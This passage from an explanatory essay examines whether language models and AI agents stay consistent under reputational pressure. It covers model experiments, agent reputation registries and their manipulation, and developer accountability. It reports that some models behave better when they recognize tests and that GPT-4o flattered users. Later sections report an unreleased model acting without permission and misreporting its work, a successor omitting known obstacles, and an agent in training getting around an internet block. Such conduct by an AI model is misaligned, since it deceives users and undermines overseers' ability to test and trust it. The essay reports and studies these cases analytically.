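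Bose's closest experiment to the consistency effect tested the *sunk cost fallacy*, the tendency to continue a failing project because one has already spent money on it. In the human studies that Bose uses for comparison, past spending raises the share of people who continue by about 35 percentage points. Past spending had no such effect on gpt-oss-120B, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. Sunk costs appear in as many textbooks as Asch's conformity experiments do, so models evidently don't reproduce every human bias covered in their training data, though Bose ran this experiment on only one model.

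### Holding an answer and giving it up

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model answered a question, received advice and then answered again. The model changed its mind 17 percent of the time when it could see its first answer and 33 percent of the time when it could not. It usually abandoned a displayed answer that was wrong, so it was not just copying the earlier text.

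Deutsch and Gerard's students also held to a judgment more firmly when a written record of it survived, but those who wiped their answers off an erasable pad could still remember them. Once researchers delete a model's answer from the text it is given, no trace of that answer is left, so any remaining consistency must come from the weights.

Wang and Koch reminded each model of its first judgment on a moral dilemma, then gave it an argument for a different position to measure how far it would move. If that position was one or two points away on a seven-point scale, the models typically closed 30 to 50 percent of the gap. If it was four or more points away, they closed only 7 to 24 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never adopted such a distant position in 157 trials. The newer models, which included GPT-5.4 and Alibaba's Qwen-3.7-Max, accommodated a wider range of views than the older ones but resisted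 views outside that range more sharply.

On factual questions the pattern largely disappeared, and Qwen-3.7-Max did not move toward the wrong answers at all. This difference is reasonable, since on a moral dilemma a nearby view may be just as defensible as one's own. Anyone who only counted how often a model changes its answer would mistake this open-mindedness for weakness. GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max are older than the strongest models of autumn 2026, which may behave differently.

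The models gave more weight to a view when the prompt presented it as their own earlier judgment. More generally, earlier agreement can make later agreement more likely.

Groups can also change a model's position. In Wang and Koch's last study, the more capable models held out against a majority of other copies of themselves but gave in when all of them disagreed. One became firmer when it had a single ally. Models differ widely in how much disagreement they withstand. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to switch only when more than 70 percent of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini did so at 40 to 50 percent. Models may shift even without disagreement. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* reports that most models' stated opinions drift after a few messages with other agents.

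### Conflicting evidence

Whether a model should change its answer depends on how good the objection is. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, published in June, varied this deliberately. They asked four models how far they agreed with 12 health claims, then had each model write a claim contradicting its own position. The researchers attributed the contradiction to one of four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user (1) to the World Health Organization (4). They also attached one of four grades of evidence, from a small pilot study (1) to a large randomized trial (4). Their measure of persuasion is

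points moved toward the contradiction / (source × evidence).

A model that moves one point for a Reddit user with a pilot study scores 1. One that moves four points for the World Health Organization with a large trial scores 4/16, or 0.25. A model that doesn't move scores 0. The table gives the average scores.

| Model | Clearly false claims | Real effects, overstated | Reasonable claims in absolute terms |
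|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Grok-3 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.73 |

All four models moved least on the clearly false claims, which Qi and Lerman describe as near-immunity. The term fits Qwen better than Llama, whose average of 0.26 could include large movements under strong evidence. Qi and Lerman report that no model reversed its position on a false claim, although Grok and Llama shifted somewhat on topics such as 5G when the source was authoritative.

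Softening the other claims is often sensible. A careful doctor who had said a treatment *always* works would do the same after reading a contrary trial. The trials the models read did not exist, but the models could not check this. The comparison between models is less certain, because each model wrote its own contradictions, and one that writes weak contradictions will appear to keep to its claims.

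Qi and Lerman call this cognitive dissonance, but a conflict between a belief and outside evidence puts little pressure on anyone to stand by an earlier act. Kundu and Goswami (2025) apply the term even more loosely in *AI Through the Human Lens*. They gave three models about 200 scenarios meant to provoke dissonance and found that the models contradicted themselves and rationalized at length. Another language model scored the responses, so this is weaker evidence than a measured change of position.

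### Recognizing a test

The nearest equivalent to comparing people's public and private conduct is checking whether a model behaves differently when the text suggests that someone is testing it. Developers have reported that the written reasoning of some of their models includes statements that a situation looks like a test, and that these models tend to behave better in those cases.

Models do not always change their behavior in the same direction when they recognize a test, however. Bose summarizes research on reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. These models refuse more requests when a prompt resembles an audit, but they comply more when it seems hypothetical, and they carry out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they recognize the situation as unreal. A test can suggest both that somebody is checking and that nothing real will happen, whereas a child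 alone with the stickers knew that nobody was watching but had no reason to doubt that the stickers were real.

Some models also answer a questionnaire differently when they can recognize it. In *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, the o1 model's answers to a standard alcohol questionnaire indicated hazardous drinking when it could not tell which questionnaire it was, and its scores were lower when it could. GPT-4o models' scores changed little on alcohol but a great deal on mental health. People often understate their drinking to a doctor because they fear the doctor's opinion. Models have no drinking to hide, and imitating how people fill in such forms would be enough to produce the lower score.

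Given these results, a model's good behavior in a test is uncertain evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Developers train models partly by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer, which could lead models to behave better in situations that resemble evaluation, even if no single test has consequences for them. The results therefore don't show that a model fears the tester.

### What would need a stake

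Imitation could explain most of these patterns. Someone who takes a position at the start of a letter usually still holds it at the end, so a program that predicts human writing well will tend to stand by whatever position the text already contains, even one that somebody else wrote. Imitation could also explain the effect of free choice on the Putin ratings, since published accounts of the experiment describe that effect. The models' tendency to give in to users may come more from training, because people often prefer answers that agree with them.

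Deterrence needs a real penalty, such as the builder's loss of work. The model faced no penalty for contradicting itself in any of these experiments, and each new conversation began with no record of what it had said before.

If a model keeps its promises after being told that its record will follow it, it might be doing so because people in stories do when their reputations are in danger. A better experiment would separate the description of a penalty from the penalty itself. One group of models would read that they lose future work by breaking promises, but would not lose any. Another group would read nothing about a penalty but would lose work, over many rounds, whenever they broke a promise. A model that only imitates people should respond to the description. Only a system that learns from its losses, through further training or a lasting memory, could respond to a penalty that nobody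 had described to it. It would also need a record that outlasts the conversation, as an agent with its own account and ratings might have.

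## Reputation for AI agents under a lasting identity

An AI system could face something like the builder's situation if it kept one account and collected ratings there. A *persistent agent* is an AI system that acts over a long period under one identity, with some memory of what it did. Suppose a software company runs an agent that buys tiles, timber and ovens for builders. A builder sends it money, the agent places the orders and keeps a fee, and the builder rates it afterward. The company is the agent's *principal*, the person or firm that it acts for and that others can hold accountable for what it does.

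Social enforcement requires identification, a record, observers who act on that record, and something to lose. All four conditions are harder to meet for this agent than for a human builder.

### Where enforcement can fail

An AI agent can run as many copies at once. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, opens with an imagined agent that creates seventeen copies of itself, and asks how many actors there are. If a company runs 200 copies of its buying agent under one account, a bad rating for one copy counts against all of them. If each copy has its own account, 1,000 ratings average only five per copy, too few for builders to learn much from. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes proposals to give each running instance of a system its own identifier, but says it is too early to know whether they will work at scale.

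The record can also be accurate but out of date. The company might replace the model behind its agent and keep the name and the 4,000 ratings. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) argues that existing schemes treat an agent's identity as a label that third parties vouch for, and cannot tie the running program to a particular model. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, add that older reputation systems assume fairly stable identities and don't address replaced code. They propose a verifiable link between the responsible user, the agent's code and the account. Builders who could see that the code had changed would still have to decide how much weight to give the old ratings.

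Erasing the agent's memory leaves its ratings intact, so builders can still avoid it. But an agent with no record of having promised delivery by Friday has no reason to treat Friday as a deadline, and it cannot connect a bad rating to what it did. The company can also open a new account for the agent, which takes even less effort for software than for a person, and then only distrust of newcomers would deter builders from using it. Finally, the agent has no living expenses, so if builders stop using it, the loss of income falls on the company.

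### Agents that gossip

Some researchers have tested whether agents built on language models use reputations when they have the chance. Many of these studies use the *donation game*, in which one player can give up a little so that another gains more.

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), a study of multi-agent systems, each agent judges how satisfied it is with a partner after an interaction. The language model then decides whether to gossip about that partner and with whom, using a database of relationships and reputations from earlier interactions. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) objects that this experiment included altruistic agents from the start. It also criticizes a 2024 study by Vallinder and Hughes for giving agents a central record of everyone's conduct and for using games with a fixed end.

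In a game with a known last round, self-interested players have no reason to help in any round, as in the chain-store paradox. If language models help one another anyway in such a game, concern for reputation cannot be the reason. They may be reproducing the generosity of people in their training text.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* uses self-interested agents with no central record, who post public gossip while playing a repeated donation game. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) summarizes the result as showing that gossip in ordinary language can sustain cooperation when each agent reads the others' messages before deciding. Public messages make it likely that a giver knows the recipient's record, which indirect reciprocity requires. But gossip in a closed game comes from a fixed set of players, whereas in an open market anyone can join and one person can post gossip under many identities.

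### A public register of agents

The most ambitious attempt to give agents portable reputations is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for Ethereum. Ethereum is a *blockchain*, a ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single party can rewrite it. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, published the first draft in August 2025, and the system went live on Ethereum's main network on January 29, 2026. It consists of three registries:

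- The *identity registry* gives each agent a numbered token that points to a file describing the agent and where to reach it.
- The *reputation registry* stores ratings from clients, who can withdraw a rating but cannot delete it. Anyone can attach a reply, such as proof of a refund.
- The *validation registry* is meant to store independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might repeat the job with its own money at risk, or verify a cryptographic proof that the agent ran the right program.

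The owner of an identity token can sell it. Because ratings are attached to the token's number, the buyer also acquires the agent's reputation, and later clients may not notice the sale.

One version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specification limited ratings to between 0 and 100 and required an agent to authorize each client who rated it. The registry that went live accepts almost any number as a rating from anyone except the agent's owner and operators, whether or not the rater has used the agent.

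In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every agent registration and rating on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. Of the 173,473 registered agents, many had no description file and few offered a service. The researchers also looked for *Sybil* raters, accounts that seem to act together because one party controls them.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
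|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid rating once those raters are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The ratings would be hard to use even if they were honest. Some clients rate out of 5 and others out of 100 under the same heading, and some enter an agent's revenue in dollars. A simple average also lets one rater set the score. To move an average of *m* over *n* ratings to a target *t*, the rater submits

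(*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*.

If the buying agent has nine ratings that average 90, a rival can lower the average to 50 by submitting a rating of 10 × 50 − 9 × 90 = −310. Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single rating of about −155,000 would lower the average of the most-rated agent, which has 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, to zero. They put the median cost of manipulating a reputation at 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two networks.

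The standard's designers foresaw some of these problems. They warned in the specification that unfiltered averages are open to Sybil attacks, and they expected other services to work out which raters deserve trust. Xiong and colleagues found that no reputation system for raters existed yet and that the validation registry had not reached the main networks. Agents registered on several blockchains had unrelated scores on each, so their records did not follow them across markets. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a second study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, that also found many registrations and little activity, with the richer evidence concentrated in a few agents. Both studies cover the system's first months, and a small group of working agents could still build useful records.

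### A reputation worth stealing

Even if ratings were accurate, an agent with an excellent record might cheat, because builders would trust it with more money. In the earlier model, the builder gained 1 from cutting corners, whatever his reputation. In *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026), the gain grows with reputation.

Their agent has a score and a *maturity*, which measures how much evidence supports the score. Both run from 0 to 1 and together determine the volume of money that clients entrust to the agent each period. In the version they solve by computer, volume is the square root of the product of score and maturity. An agent with a score of 0.81 and a maturity of 0.01 handles a volume of 0.09. With the same score and a maturity of 0.81, it handles 0.81.

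Each period the agent can serve its clients and earn a fee, or take part of the money and start again with a poor reputation. Say that builders entrust the buying agent with 1, that it can steal half of this, that its fee is 5 percent, and that re-entering the market costs 0.1. Cheating brings 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and honesty brings 0.05, so cheating gains 0.35 at once. For any volume *v*, the immediate gain is

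(0.5 − 0.05)*v* − 0.1 = 0.45*v* − 0.1.

At a volume of 0.2 this is −0.01, so the agent gains nothing by cheating. It starts to gain from cheating once builders trust it with a volume above about 0.22.

A deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats can remove the gain. Suppose the deposit is a share *d* of the volume, and that tying up the money costs 2 percent of it each period. A cheat loses *d*, while an honest agent pays 0.02*d*, so at a volume of 1 the immediate gain falls to

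0.35 − 0.98*d*.

That is zero when *d* is 0.35 / 0.98, or about 36 percent. The calculation leaves out the cost of doing the job well, which also makes cheating more attractive. If careful service cost 0.02, the deposit would have to be about 38 percent.

It also leaves out the future income that a cheat gives up. The full model adds this by comparing two sums: the gain from cheating now plus the discounted value of starting again, and the fee from honesty now plus the discounted value of carrying on with a good name. Gatta and colleagues derive a simple formula for the case in which reputation changes very slowly. If the agent's volume stays at 1 while it is honest, the fees are worth

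0.05 / (1 − *δ*),

where *δ* is the discount factor. If a restarted agent handles a volume of only 0.01, which is their standard assumption, its future fees add almost nothing to the 0.4 that it gets from cheating.

| Discount factor | Value of cheating now | Value of staying honest | Smallest deposit that deters cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (only today counts) | 0.40 | 0.05 | 36% |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 17% |
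| 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 8% |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | None |

Future income therefore replaces much of the deposit an agent would otherwise need, and all of it if the agent is patient. Gatta and colleagues link the discount factor to how often clients arrive, so a busy agent counts as patient. But a company that plans to shut its agent down next month would be impatient however busy the agent was.

At a discount factor *δ* of 0.85, a better reputation makes the agent less trustworthy. It prefers honesty while its volume is below about 0.58 and prefers to steal above that, so builders who watched it behave well while little money was at stake would be misled. More volume makes stealing more attractive only when the stealable share times (1 − *δ*) is larger than the fee. With half of the money stealable and a fee of 0.05, more volume gives the agent more reason to stay honest once the discount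 factor is above 0.9.

The penalty is weaker when a cheat can recover quickly. If a new account could handle a volume of 0.2 from the start, cheating at a discount factor of 0.9 would be worth 0.49 instead of 0.40, almost as much as honesty. Still, in Gatta and colleagues' computer solutions, making a cheat start again generally deterred cheating better than lowering the score on its old account, because the old account keeps its maturity and one bad rating does little to a long record. A marketplace that catches a cheat should therefore close the account, provided that new accounts start with little trust.

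Besides tying up money, deposits can reduce the effort that agents put into their work. Gatta and colleagues found this effect when they considered only agents that stay honest. A larger deposit makes each unit of business less profitable, so the agent has less reason to attract more of it through good service. An alternative is to reduce what the agent can steal. In the example, cheating would bring no immediate gain, even without a deposit, if only 15 percent of the money were stealable. ERC-8183, a related proposal from February 2026, holds a client's payment until an evaluator accepts the work, which requires the evaluator to be honest.

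The model assumes that feedback is accurate and predictable. Gatta and colleagues leave testing it on real agent markets to later work. The percentages illustrate how the model's parts fit together and aren't a guide to what a marketplace should charge.

### Shared memory and graded evidence

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) presents Cairn, a service where agents look up a tool, a data source or another agent before using it and rate it afterward. Each rating includes a reason that other agents can read. A rating's weight halves every three days, and Cairn reports a confidence level with each score.

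An unrated agent starts at 0.5 with zero confidence, so a newcomer looks different from an agent that many raters found mediocre. One rating of zero lowers the score only to 0.46, so a single rater can't move it as far as a rating of −155,000 can in ERC-8004. Ten zeros at once lower it to about 0.18, but it recovers to about 0.28 after three days without further ratings. A cheat can therefore regain a neutral score by waiting, without taking a new name.

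Chard and colleagues tested the scoring in simulations with agents that followed fixed scripts. Some answered correctly for a while and then always wrongly, and the system caught 95 percent of them within the simulated period. But detection of liars collapsed when agents refused to deal with anyone below a minimum score. The avoided agents did no more work, so no new evidence kept their scores low. Detection stayed nearly perfect when partners were chosen at random, but some agents then had to deal with liars.

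The system also failed suddenly once there were about as many agents slandering honest ones as there were honest raters. On all three ERC-8004 networks, more than half of the raters looked like Sybils. Cairn requires a key to submit ratings, which helps only if one person cannot easily get many keys.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, propose judging an agent by how thoroughly its work was checked, with a separate record for each type of task. In their example, one agent has completed 500 debugging jobs, with a 92 percent success rate according to automated tests. Another has completed 50 debugging jobs and 30 security audits, and expert reviewers judged 85 percent of the audits successful. For an audit of a program that handles $10 million, the first agent would rank higher on a single overall score, but their system would choose the second.

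This is consistent with Mischel's finding that behavior in one type of situation only weakly predicts behavior in another. Cairn pools low-effort opinions and depends on most raters being honest, whereas AgentReputation uses fewer, more laborious checks and depends on the reviewers. Expert review also makes it harder for newcomers to build a record. Chishti and colleagues suggest larger deposits or low-risk trial tasks for newcomers, but have not tested any part of the design.

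### Who responds to the penalty

In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) argues that nobody can shame an AI agent into compliance, or imprison or fine it in any meaningful way, because its goals come from outside. But Xu also proposes that agents pledge their reputations as collateral for loans. The threat of losing that reputation works on whoever wants the agent to keep earning, which for now usually means the principal. Gatta and colleagues avoid the question of whom the threat deters by treating the agent and whoever controls it as a single decision-maker.

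A reputation system can improve a market even if no agent cares about its reputation. In *DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, 2026), a coordinating program assigns tasks to agents based partly on their past results and isolates those that behave maliciously. The system contained 99.3 percent of malicious output. Because it relies on exclusion, it would work even on a program that had no information that it was being rated.

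A penalty deters only a decision-maker that takes it into account. An agent could do so if it were instructed to protect its rating and could read that rating before each job. The gossiping agents are of this kind, since they read messages before they choose. An agent could also learn from its losses if its developer trained it on them. *The Reciprocity Gradient* examines whether agents can discover cooperation based on reputation through training alone.

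A response by the company may look the same in the ratings as one by the agent, but the timing should differ. After a run of complaints, an agent that responds to its own record could change its conduct on the next job. If only the company responds, the agent will go on as before until someone rewrites its instructions or replaces the model. Even then, the company's control is imperfect, because a model can answer the same question differently at different times.

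If the principal is the one who responds to a penalty, the penalty has to reach the principal. This requires connecting an AI's actions to the people best able to control it, which *How to Count AIs* calls the "thin" problem of AI identity. Registration alone doesn't solve it. One platform's account registered 6,975 agents on the Base network and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses, so the registering account is little help in identifying who runs an agent.

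Suppose the company runs ten buying agents, each entrusted with 1, and has a discount factor of 0.85. If builders rate each agent separately, the company can steal through one and keep the other nine in good standing. If they rate the company, it would lose the business of all ten by stealing through one. But it could still steal through all ten at once, which would bring 10 × 0.4 = 4, compared with about 3.3 for staying honest. To prevent this, builders would need a deposit, or a court that could find the company and make it repay them.

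## How a developer's reputation shapes a model's consistency

The software company with the buying agent probably pays a *developer*, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, for the language model inside the agent. The developer trained the model and can change it. If the agent breaks its promises, builders blame the software company, which complains to the developer or moves to a rival. People who use the developer's own chatbot can complain directly to the developer, and so can journalists and regulators. The developer may then retrain the model, test the next one differently or hold back its release.

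A building firm responds to complaints about an apprentice in much the same way. Because it loses work, it trains him better or sends someone else. But the apprentice also knows he could lose his job, and he may take more care before anyone complains. The experiments on language models don't show a model behaving more carefully for that reason. Pressure on a model's conduct therefore has to work through the developer, which must notice the fault, lose something by it and know how to correct it. Deterrence applies only to the developer. Retraining is closer to internalization, since the new habit is supposed to last when nobody is checking, and withholding a model is a form of exclusion.

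### A flattering update

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company could see by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

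Outsiders had noticed the sycophancy too. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. The programmer Simon Willison heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it. Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin", and two days later OpenAI published the fuller one.

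A model that agrees with everyone is also inconsistent across situations. If a homeowner asks whether $10,000 is too much for her kitchen, and her builder asks whether it is too little, the model may tell both that they are right.

OpenAI trains a model by scoring its answers on several signals, including whether they are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

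Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. If approval has a weight of *w* and the main signal has the rest, the honest answer gets

0.9(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.9 − 0.4*w*

and the flattering answer gets 0.6 + 0.2*w*. The flattering answer wins once *w* is above 0.5. A change that gives approval a weight of 0.3 does no harm, and neither does a second change of the same size on its own. If the developer makes both, the weight reaches 0.6 and training starts to favor flattery.

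OpenAI could have stopped the GPT‑4o update before release. Some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no test for flattery to weigh against their reaction. It released the update because these users approved, a decision it later called wrong. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

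Customers can therefore push a developer toward or away from inconsistency. Car owners in California returned more often to inspectors who had passed their cars, and chatbot users may likewise reward a model that takes their side. OpenAI's users liked the model's answers in a trial, and complaints became loud only when people saw many of them. This single episode doesn't show how many customers prefer agreement to consistency.

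### The model that users wanted back

Four months later, on August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the reversal came within 24 hours, while Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, says it took days.

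Lai analyzed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and 13 percent described relying on it, for example at work. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." The app and account had not changed, but this user thought somebody else was now answering. Users' rights came up in 28 percent of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 15 percent of the others. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users.

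The protest was small for the result it achieved. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts up to March 2026. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so roughly one account posted for every 80,000 users. In 37 percent of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, users mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, and in 28 percent they said nothing else was an adequate substitute. These percentages are approximate because Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o.

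OpenAI (2026) says that feedback from the protest also directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led to more controls over how warm ChatGPT sounds. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing it each day. If that figure counts everyone who used ChatGPT, it includes people on free accounts, who had not been offered the model back, and so would understate how popular GPT-4o was among those who could choose it.

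OpenAI was now under pressure from critics of flattery, who wanted the model changed, and from its most devoted users, who wanted it left alone. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o as known for its people-pleasing style, and some of its defenders valued it for that. OpenAI, however, had presented GPT-5 as an improvement partly because it led to less unhealthy emotional reliance.

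Observers can also be wrong about what has changed. Protesters called the newer models cold and robotic, but according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), no earlier published study had tested such claims. If the paper's title is a fair summary of its results, the protesters misidentified the change, and a developer that made its next model warmer in response would be correcting a fault the model did not have.

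### One name, several models

OpenAI released five major updates to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o in its first year, about one every ten weeks, and later admitted that it had said too little about them in its release notes. A review from May 2024 and one from April 2025 could therefore describe quite different conduct under the same name. From September 2025, ChatGPT could also switch to a different model partway through a sensitive conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o.

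In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou measured this kind of change in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave the same tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that behavior had changed a great deal in three months, improving on some tasks and worsening on others. GPT-4 became much less accurate at saying whether a number was prime. Critics replied that the first version of the test had used only prime numbers. On such a test, a model that switched from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering "not prime" would seem to have lost an ability it never had. A business that relied on GPT-4's answers would still have noticed the change.

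Those models are long out of date, but developers now publish some such comparisons themselves. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in an internal test the newer model ran its own code through known browser flaws in 53.5 percent of attempts, and the older one in 31.5 percent. OpenAI responded by tightening the limits on risky requests, and acknowledged that this made the new model less useful than its predecessor for permitted security work. A security firm that had done nothing wrong would find its assistant refusing jobs it had accepted in September. Pressure on a developer to be safe can thus make its models less consistent over time.

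Business customers can avoid some of this by using a fixed version. Companies usually reach a model through an *API*, a service that lets their programs send the model text and receive answers. OpenAI's API offers dated versions, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, which are meant to stay unchanged. It also offered chatgpt-4o-latest, which was updated to match the version in ChatGPT. A company that uses a model to sort invoices can test a dated version once and rely on it for months.

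Fixed versions help only customers who chose one, and only for as long as the developer keeps it. Wu notes that OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest on February 17, 2026, and had not published a dated copy of the later GPT-4o. A programmer could use the November 2024 version but not the one that many protesters had been talking to. OpenAI lets organizations keep certain older models in ChatGPT for a limited transition period, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. A fixed version also keeps its flaws, and it may still answer the same question differently on different days, as happened with the moral dilemmas.

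### Published rules as pledges

Developers also state publicly how their models should behave. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its model, Claude. The model has to keep the commitments its developer makes, just as a building firm's fitters have to follow the code of conduct the firm publishes.

Like the energy pledges, such a document has the most force when somebody can check whether the developer follows it. The Model Spec already discouraged flattery when OpenAI released the April 2025 update, so critics could accuse OpenAI of breaking its own rule, which is harder to dismiss than a complaint about tone. OpenAI conceded that stating its goals was not enough without good tests of whether its models met them. It also pledged to block a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when user trials went well.

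*SpecEval*, a 2025 paper by Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues, is the most direct check on whether models follow such rules. It tested 16 models from six developers against the developers' own published guidelines, used the developers' models to judge the answers, and found systematic gaps between the guidelines and the models' behavior. A developer can less easily dispute a failure identified by its own model, but a judge trained by the same company may share the faults it is meant to detect.

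Observers can check the developer's conduct as well as the model's. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, from July 2025, compares OpenAI's public statements about flattery with what it did. Such comparisons are easier when a company has made one clear promise. OpenAI, however, has two overlapping documents about severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is for models covered by the European Union's AI Act. The *Frontier Governance Framework* warns that the two may define catastrophic risk differently.

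A developer can also change its rules. Even if it does so openly, a user who read the old rules may miss the change and keep expecting behavior the developer no longer promises.

### A release held back

OpenAI's pledge to block launches over bad behavior faced a test on September 28, 2026, when the company said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October as planned. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, or gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on those points.

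No customer had used GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody outside could have penalized OpenAI for its conduct. If reputation influenced the decision, it was because OpenAI expected a penalty. It had reason to expect one, because in July agents it was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and on September 20 an agent in training got around a block on internet access and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for a time. But a company that cared only about safety would have made the same decision, so the decision isn't evidence of how much each motive mattered.

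The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra were also connected to persistence, which customers want. Jain said the model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. A more persistent model finishes more work but is also more likely to go past what the user authorized. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that there is a trade-off for anything regarding safety and alignment.

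OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, nearly two months after shelving its predecessor, GPT-6.1, partly over what that model told users about its work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's findings from the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it acts as intended, but it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work. OpenAI therefore released GPT-6.2 with a fault similar to one that had helped keep GPT-6.1 from release. However, the card compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, so the new model may still be more candid than GPT-6.1.

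The new model also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. That weakens the effect of a developer's reputation on a model's consistency, because a developer corrects the faults it finds, and tests reveal fewer faults if a model behaves better during them than in ordinary use. OpenAI did publish these results, which gives outsiders a record they can use to hold it accountable.

### How much a developer can lose

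Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, an account of the company's filing for its first public share sale, reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage. An unhappy customer can therefore cut its spending without waiting for a contract to end. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of roughly 5 percent each.

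The AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Losing one of its five largest customers for a year would therefore cost Anthropic more than a 3 percent fine. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the filing also warns investors that people could sue the company over harm its models cause.

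Large customers mostly notice faults that affect their own work, so they have less reason to punish a developer for breaking a promise that protects other people. Anthropic may be an example. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Its stated annualized revenue was $14 billion that month and over $30 billion in April.

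Customers did not desert Anthropic, but we can't tell from these figures what effect the change had. Revenue had already grown about twelvefold, from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, and nobody knows how fast it would have grown if the pledge had stayed. Some customers may never have heard of the pledge. Others may have disliked the change but kept buying because Claude was the best tool for their work.

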